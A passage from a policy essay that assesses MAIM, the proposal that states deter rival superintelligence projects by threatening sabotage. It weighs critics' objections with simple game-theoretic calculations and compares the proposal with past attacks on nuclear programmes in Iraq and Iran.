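Hendrycks and Khoja reply that spies and military hackers prepare operations against rivals even when little is at stake, because that is their job. They expect attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is persuasive for the lower steps of the ladder but less so for physical attacks, which a head of government has to order and answer for. Without agreed limits on AI development, the two governments also have no shared threshold for when sabotage would be justified.

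Whether recommending MAIM makes war more likely depends on whether its prediction about sabotage is correct. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from any race to superintelligence. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that states would resort to sabotage anyway, agreed signals and inspections make war less likely. But if states would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, a government that adopts MAIM as policy creates a new danger. Inspections and a reliable way to communicate are worth having in either case, but the threats are much harder to justify if the prediction is wrong.

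### What the threat does to the incentive to defect

In the running example, complying is worth 10 (C) and automated research has raised the payoff from defecting alone (T) to 28. If the threat of sabotage lowers what a defector gets after a timely response (P) from 4 to −8, the deterrence threshold falls from 75 to 50 percent. But the threat doesn't make a timely response any more likely. In the earlier example, automated research had cut that chance to 24 percent. Defecting is then worth

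0.24 × (−8) + 0.76 × 28 = 19.4,

almost twice as much as complying. To deter a defector with a 24 percent chance of a timely response, the other side would have to lower P to −47. And if the project is certain to stay hidden until it is finished, no penalty will deter it, because the defector will never have to pay.

Sabotage might also fail to lower P far enough. Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it. In the example, this would make P equal to C and the threshold 100 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway, because the state has to spend money on defence and may choose slower research methods to avoid provoking an attack. It also warns others of its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

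The state described in that reply has not stopped, so the objection partly stands. But it is weaker when the aim is a slowdown at human level. A country that complies with such a slowdown keeps its data centres and can go on using and selling the AI it has, while one that is physically attacked may lose all of this. P could therefore be well below C, and the threat should work better as a penalty for breaking a slowdown than as a way to make a country give up advanced AI altogether.

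MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line, the limit that triggers a response. Nobody should be able to take the forbidden action without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and both sides must know where it is. The next two require that the state making the threat be able and willing to carry it out. Finally, the damage must exceed what the target expects to gain, and the target must weigh the two when deciding what to do. MIRI thinks MAIM has serious trouble meeting the conditions on the red line, the ability to stop a project, and the size of the gain.

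### Seeing the project in time

MAIM depends on governments knowing how close their rivals are to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that chips and data centres are easy to count but a poor measure of progress, because new algorithms and better ways of learning from data can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers when it released its R1 model in January 2025, although their intelligence agencies had been watching China's AI programme for years.

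Monitoring also becomes a larger task as frontier AI development spreads to more laboratories and sites. China has an advantage here, since its security services can watch foreigners and its own researchers more freely than American services can. Each side may also spread false information to make itself look less advanced. A spy who can judge a rival's progress can probably copy some of its methods, so the monitoring that MAIM needs might speed up the race.

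Arnold describes two errors a state could make. It may miss a breakthrough and later find that a rival has superintelligence. Or it may see the rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that a breakthrough is near, and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say the problem exists in any race and that MAIM's inspections would reduce it.

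It isn't clear how a state would obtain those inspections. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state that can't see whether its rival has crossed the line can't credibly threaten to respond when it does. It could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but governments have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that MAIM would rely on spying at first and that inspections would follow, since both sides would prefer them to a blind race. That could work for very large data centres, but it is less likely to work for a secret advance inside a known site.

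False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state gains less from complying if its rival may attack it regardless. Suppose a compliant state has a 20 percent chance of such an attack, which would leave it with −8. Complying is then worth 6.4 instead of 10, and the deterrence threshold rises to

(28 − 6.4) / (28 + 8) = 60 percent.

A more severe punishment can't fully solve this problem, because it also falls on innocent states. However severe the punishment, it deters defection only if defectors are more likely to be attacked than states that comply. If the attacker can't tell them apart, the threat gives neither a reason to hold back.

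### A red line that research crosses gradually

AI improves in small steps, so there is no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack to trigger a response. Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point in America's progress China would act. MIRI adds that a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A foreign government would also know less about a new model than its developers, who can't always predict what it will be able to do and can improve it considerably after its main training.

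Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line, because a huge fleet of AIs designing its successors with no human help would be hard to mistake for anything else. They also say that a red line can be useful without being exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet no country has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that require people to act "reasonably". Talks between governments could make the line clearer over time, and an early act of minor sabotage could serve as a warning. But Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack whenever a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague.

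The comparison with the power grid is weak because a state that waits to see whether a recursion was serious may by then be unable to defend itself. The United States can wait after an attack on its grid, since a blackout would be obvious, and then decide whether the attack was bad enough to warrant a response.

A line set at full automation would also give a late warning. The recent growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research would not have triggered it. By Amdahl's law, the last steps of automation add the most speed, so the line would be crossed just as research became fastest and rivals had the least time to respond.

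MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. Governments can monitor both more easily than they can monitor research, though drawing the line there would delay some of AI's benefits. An agreed slowdown could also make the line clearer. If both countries have promised to train models only at declared sites, a large training run anywhere else is a breach, whatever the model can do.

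### Damage that only causes delay

A project can recover from sabotage. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and restore an earlier copy. Wildeford and Delaney point out that companies can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. MIRI doubts that any single attack would reach enough of a project's hardware to stop it.

A state would need to do a great deal of damage to slow a project substantially. Under the square-root rule used earlier, an attacker must disable three-quarters of a project's chips to halve its pace, and 99 percent to cut its pace to a tenth. Even after that cut, a project with a research multiplier of 10 would work at the ordinary human pace.

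MIRI's essay also describes tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies. In two of these, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both still made progress, but more slowly, and the writer had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. The games are weak evidence because the sample is limited, as the essay acknowledges, and because the players and organisers have to guess how well sabotage would work.

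MIRI concludes that delay alone is too small a penalty to deter a state that hopes to dominate the world. Under MAIM, states would then have to threaten wider punishment, which is more dangerous than threatening only the project. Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

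Sabotage that only delays a defector can still stop a breakout if the other side uses the delay. Suppose a defector is about to overtake a leader that has been pausing, and sabotage interrupts the defector's work for three months. If the leader resumes at a multiplier of 10, it can gain 30 months of ordinary progress in that time. The defector has then lost its chance to overtake, but the slowdown is over and the leader is racing, so the sabotage hasn't restored the agreement.

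Two countries that constantly sabotage each other would also develop AI more slowly. But this is a poor substitute for an agreed slowdown, because neither country would dare to spend the extra time on safety, and both would hide as much of their work as they could.

### Whether the target would hit back

Sabotage may be dangerous for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China could therefore risk nuclear war by hacking an American project to disrupt it, and a missile strike would be even riskier. This means the United States could answer MAIM with threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

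Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the attempt to dominate everyone else is the real act of aggression and that sabotage is self-defence. They reject the RAND commentary's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive". They may be right about the ethics, but the country under attack will probably see the sabotage as aggression and respond to it as such. To address this, they propose an escalation ladder, which lets each side learn how serious the other is before anyone fires a missile.

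The ladder may become less useful as AI improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who prefer deterrence to racing because it slows both sides, worry that AI could improve surveillance and computer security so much that covert sabotage stops working. They warn that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if missiles were the only remaining way to disrupt a project. A government would have to choose between doing almost nothing and starting a war, and its rival might well bet that it would do almost nothing.

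### Prevention instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. Among other things, a nuclear attack is visible, everyone knows who launched it, and the victim can almost certainly hit back. They find that each of these features is either missing or doubtful in MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider this the wrong test, because MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation and so doesn't require weapons that survive a first strike. A state disrupts a dangerous project before it can do harm, much as the United States has tried to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons. The threat can also deter when nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that fears losing its project doesn't need to know which country would be responsible.

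But giving up retaliation has a cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the AGI race, shows what retaliation contributes in the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of making the attempt. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

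With D = 100 and I = 5, a state with a 90 percent chance of disarming its enemy attacks for any prize above about 17. If the chance is 10 percent, it attacks only for a prize above 950. A state whose weapons would survive an attack can therefore wait during a crisis, because it would still be able to respond.

In the paper's model of the AGI race, there is no such second strike. The country that finishes second is powerless if the winner controls its AI, and it shares the disaster if the winner doesn't. So under MAIM a state has to act before the rival's project is complete, when it is still unsure what the project is. (The "preemption" in the paper's title means developing AGI first, not attacking.)

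### How fast the window closes

Arnold fears that a breakthrough could happen before foreign governments understood it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to both that most projections allow months or years, which would leave plenty of time for disruption. If the time were shorter, states could use MAIM's inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

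Whether the threat works depends largely on which side is right about speed. The table assumes that spies need three months on average to discover a recursion, that they are equally likely to find it at any time, and that the government then needs one month to decide and act. It shows the chance of a timely response and whether that chance is high enough to deter a defector in the running example.

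| Months from recursion to superintelligence | Chance of a timely response | Deters if P = 4 | Deters if P = −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 97% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 81% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 63% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 49% | No | No |
| 2 | 28% | No | No |
| 1 | 0% | No | No |

With the milder penalty (P = 4), deterrence works only if the recursion lasts at least 5.2 months. A harsher penalty, with P at −8, reduces this minimum to 3.1 months, but lowering P further to −26 reduces it only to 2.2 months. A government could get almost the same further reduction by keeping P at −8 and cutting the time it needs to decide from a month to a week.

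With the assumed spying, none of these penalties would be enough if the jump to superintelligence takes two months, as on the default trajectory in *AI 2040*, but all of them would be enough if it takes a year, Aschenbrenner's upper limit.

### The temptation to strike first

The threat of sabotage is supposed to discourage defection, but the fears behind it could also lead a state to attack a rival that has kept its promises. In a passage of *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the newsletter Import AI quotes, Burdette and Demelash find that the risk of such an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and think that whoever gets AGI first will keep its advantage.

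Automated research makes all of these beliefs more plausible. It also increases the gain from defecting, so the temptations to attack and to defect should grow together. Import AI concludes from the study that teaching leaders about powerful AI may make them more willing to attack. Yet MAIM depends on leaders understanding powerful AI, because a leader who sees no danger in a rival's project has no reason to threaten it.

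A state deciding whether to attack might value peace with a compliant rival at 10 and an attack at −5, because an attack brings retaliation and damage whether or not the rival was cheating. In the original table, a country that held back while the other raced got 0, so attacking would never have been worthwhile. If automated research makes being overtaken as bad as −20, attacking becomes the better choice once the chance that the rival is cheating exceeds 50 percent. If being overtaken is as bad as −50, that threshold falls to 25 percent.

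Now suppose that a rival has a 10 percent chance of cheating. Spies raise an alarm in 80 percent of cases when it is, but also in 10 percent of cases when it isn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09) = 47 percent.

The rival is more likely innocent than guilty, but a state that values being overtaken at −50 still attacks, while one that values it at −20 waits.

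The state might prefer to wait for better evidence but fear that an attack will soon stop working. Suppose an attack today has an 80 percent chance of stopping a real project, a failed attack gives the state a payoff of −50, and its spies will know in three months whether the project is real. If being overtaken also has a payoff of −50, waiting is better only if an attack three months from now would have more than a 42.5 percent chance of success. If the chance would fall below that, because the rival is hardening its data centres or its AI is improving quickly, the state does better to attack at once. So a state may be most tempted to attack slightly before defection becomes most attractive, while an attack can still stop the project.

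The target can make the same calculation. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects an attack once it seems close to superintelligence, and therefore considers attacking first. Complying with a slowdown is only a partial defence, because a country that has paused at human-level AI still has the chips and models to restart quickly, and its permitted safety research may look from outside like a secret project. The pause also keeps both countries in this position for a long time. If the chance of a mistaken attack is 3 percent a year, the chance of at least one over five years is about 14 percent.

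Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They see this as a reason to keep AI projects visible and vulnerable. A slowdown between the United States and China would reduce this risk only if other nuclear powers also trusted it.

Some formal work suggests that sabotage could be the usual outcome rather than an unused threat. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage. Competition gets worse when the model adds repeated play, preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. The result depends on how the model values growth and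 power, but it suggests a problem for MAIM, which needs both countries to refrain from sabotage as long as neither crosses the line.

### Reducing the fear of losing

Several researchers at RAND would rather make a rival's success less frightening. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Mazarr, who also worked on the 2025 commentary, proposes replacing threats of preventive war with a combination of mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War, and proposes that the United States deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient without disrupting its technological progress.

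In the calculation after the false alarm, if better defences raised the value of being overtaken from −50 to −20, the state would wait instead of attacking a rival that was probably innocent. A country that expects to survive coming second also has less reason to race when it suspects a rival of cheating.

But resilience doesn't slow AI development by itself, and the rideout strategy isn't meant to. Resilience can also weaken the threat of sabotage. If a country spreads its computing over many protected sites, an attack does less damage, so P rises, which raises the deterrence threshold. Governments could limit this effect by protecting their power grids, hospitals and nuclear forces first and leaving the largest training centres exposed, although the companies that own those centres would probably object.

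## What past sabotage of nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotaging AI projects to American efforts to keep Iran from building nuclear weapons. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence use the same example. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues that a treaty may need military force behind it. It claims that "this method has worked before", and cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025. To judge that claim, we need to know how long such attacks delayed the programmes and what the targeted countries did next.

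### Osirak

In June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor, which France had sold to Iraq, before it began operating. Israel had good reason to distrust the project, because Saddam Hussein had said in 1975 that buying French reactors was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

Estimates of how much plutonium Iraq's Osiraq reactor could make varied widely. Israel estimated 8 kilograms a year and France 4, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. The CIA later estimated 1 kilogram, unless Iraq altered the reactor in a way that inspectors would probably notice. The most advanced bomb designs need about 5 kilograms, which would have taken Iraq less than eight months to make at Israel's estimated rate and five years at the CIA's.

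Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Reiter doubts it caused any substantial delay. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and France could have cut off the reactor's fuel if Iraq had diverted plutonium. Iraqi scientists also had many weapon design problems left to solve, so Iraq probably would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

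Reiter also reports the opposing case, argued most fully by Jeremy Tamsett, that losing the reactor forced Iraq to try enriching uranium instead of making plutonium. Enrichment proved very difficult, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times even Israel's estimate.

After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while the new work continued out of their sight.

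Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on newer Iraqi sources, finds that Israel's raid on the reactor triggered a new, secret weapons programme but also forced it to take a slower technical route. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. But Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build one in 1979. The two accounts may be compatible, because an order doesn't guarantee much progress. Braut-Hegghammer, quoted by USC Dornsife, describes Iraq's effort before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". The dispute is therefore mostly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

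### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself between machines), attacked the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially claimed it. *Stuxnet virus sets back Iran's clock* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reported that Israel had tested the worm on nearly identical centrifuges at its own nuclear site. The attackers therefore seem to have known the plant's equipment in detail.

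Outsiders had to infer how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges there often broke, but not usually in such numbers, so Stuxnet was a plausible cause. According to their institute's follow-up report, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, the plant had almost 9,000 centrifuges. Some accounts say that Iran lost a fifth of its centrifuges because they count only those that were running, about half the total.

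Estimates differ on how long the attack delayed Iran, and even on whether it did. In January 2011 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, and the departing head of Israel's Mossad said separately that Iran's efforts had been set back by several years, but they were talking about the whole nuclear programme, which also faced sanctions. American officials later credited the cyber campaign with a delay of 18 months to two years. According to Iran Times, the follow-up report found that Iran shut down many groups of centrifuges for months and expanded the plant more slowly, but that its stock of low-enriched uranium grew without delay. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence inconclusive and thinks the attack may even have benefited Iran.

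Under the square-root rule used earlier, an AI developer that lost the same share of its chips, one in nine, would do research only about 6 percent more slowly.

### The June 2025 strikes

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war, and the United States joined in. Outsiders knew a good deal about those sites. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* says that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and had reported no diversion of uranium. The agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to the 90 percent used in weapons. This was enough uranium for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

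On 12 June Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 they still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* finds that the attacks on Iran probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges operating at Natanz and Fordow. They also destroyed the country's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. But nearly 4,000 idle centrifuges may be salvageable, and most of the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived, much of it in tunnels that the bombing blocked.

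Officials immediately disagreed about the delay. Michigan Public (2025) reported the Defense Intelligence Agency's early estimate, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* includes several others. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports the later view of American intelligence agencies.

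| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, preliminary | June 2025 | Delay of months |
| U.S. director of national intelligence | June 2025 | Years to rebuild the three main sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Delay of many years |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | Delay of one to two years |
| U.S. intelligence agencies, according to unnamed sources | Reported May 2026 | 9 to 12 months to build a bomb, up from 3 to 6 |

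Some of the estimates measure different things. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz but much less time to make one bomb from uranium it already has. Political leaders who had backed the strikes also had a reason to prefer long estimates. The latest figures imply the strikes added three to nine months to the time Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb. American agencies and the IAEA believe Iran stopped work on warheads in 2003, so the absence of a bomb since the strikes is weak evidence that the strikes delayed one.

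The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two months later, American intelligence had not changed its estimate, and the American strikes had mostly hit conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, a former intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the remaining uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. The first round had already hit the easier targets.

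Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the 2025 war. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites, but in February 2026 it told them that threats and attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable", according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By mid-November, 17 months after the first strikes, inspectors had not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency could no longer rule out that nuclear material had been diverted.

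For an AI slowdown, losing the inspectors could matter more than the months of delay gained by an attack. Suppose inspections give a 60 percent chance of a timely response, and spies alone give 20 percent. In the earlier example with T = 28 and P = −8, the deterrence threshold was 50 percent, so inspections would deter defection. If an attack on one suspicious data centre ends inspections everywhere, the chance of a timely response falls to 20 percent. Defecting is then worth 20.8 on average, about twice as much as complying.

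### Attacks on data centres

Iran's retaliation in 2026 included drone strikes on 1 March that damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

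One drone damaged the Bahrain site by landing nearby, so the drones did not have to be very accurate, according to Fortune (2026). *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

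These attacks support MAIM's claim that data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They are weaker evidence of how well a frontier AI project would survive, because Amazon's centres served ordinary customers.

### What carries over to AI

A large data centre is at least as exposed as Osirak, the Iraqi reactor, and much more exposed than Fordow, which is inside a mountain. But Arnold warns that a site is easier to find than to assess, and Osirak is an example. Israel, France and the CIA knew exactly where it was and still disagreed widely about its output.

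Chips may be harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran built its own centrifuges, but only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a defector might not be able to buy from them. Iran's uranium survived in tunnels, and a model would be much easier to save because its developer can copy the weights to another city before an attack. David Albright told Reuters that killing scientists can destroy know-how. But if AI systems do most of the research, much of the know-how is in the models, and copying them preserves it.

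A delay of months has a larger effect when research is fast. Suppose an attack disables three-quarters of a defector's chips for six months, halving the project's pace. With a research multiplier of 1, the project loses three months of ordinary progress. With a multiplier of 10, it loses 30 months, but it still makes 30 months of progress with its remaining chips, more than enough to overtake a paused leader that was six months ahead. The defector therefore loses far more progress than Iraq would have lost to a similar attack, but the attack may still fail to prevent a breakout.

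The backlash could also matter less in AI if events move quickly. Iraq's secret programme took ten years to get close to a bomb. A country whose project is two months from superintelligence has little time to build a new one underground, though it would have plenty of time in a slowdown that lasts a decade, as Plan A intends.

The leading AI countries could also rebuild more easily than Iraq could. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that an attack may persuade a state with a small nuclear programme to give up. It also suggests that a state that has mastered the technology can rebuild sooner, has more invested in doing so, and may speed up after an attack. In AI, the United States and China would be advanced states of this kind. The hypothesis rests on very few cases, since the brief counts only three comparable attacks before 2011.

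The greatest difference is the risk of retaliation. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The same brief notes that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but never did, and China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and damaged American bases. In November 2026 American intelligence estimated that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to the Hindustan Times' *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*.

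### Did the threats deter anyone?

An attack can delay a programme without deterring anyone, but MAIM needs the threat to work before an attack is necessary. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes how Israel put diplomatic pressure on Iraq before the Osirak raid. According to Reiter, Israeli agents had also blown up reactor parts in France in 1979. Iraq continued regardless. After the raid, Saddam said he wanted a bomb to deter Israel. Fear of another attack led him to continue the programme in secret.

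Stuxnet couldn't have deterred Iran while it was secret, because the Iranians probably didn't know why their centrifuges were failing. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who studied the case, argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. On that view, Stuxnet may be better evidence that fear of a wider war restrained the attackers than that sabotage deterred Iran.

The 2025 case is less clear. Despite years of American and Israeli threats, Iran accumulated highly enriched uranium from 2021, but it apparently stopped short of building a bomb. Fear of an attack may have been one reason, though sanctions and the hope of a deal could also explain it. Threats since then have had little visible effect. American intelligence judged in July 2026 that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says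 Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). In November Iran cited President Trump's threats against its nuclear facilities as a reason for not discussing the inspectors' return.

Looking only at countries that were attacked makes deterrence seem weaker than it is, because it leaves out any government that gave up its nuclear plans for fear of an attack. But the one plausible success among these three cases, Iran's decision to stop short of a weapon, did not protect Iran. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, concludes that the war seems to show the folly of staying just below the nuclear threshold, and that Iran must now choose between limiting its programme and resuming work on a bomb.
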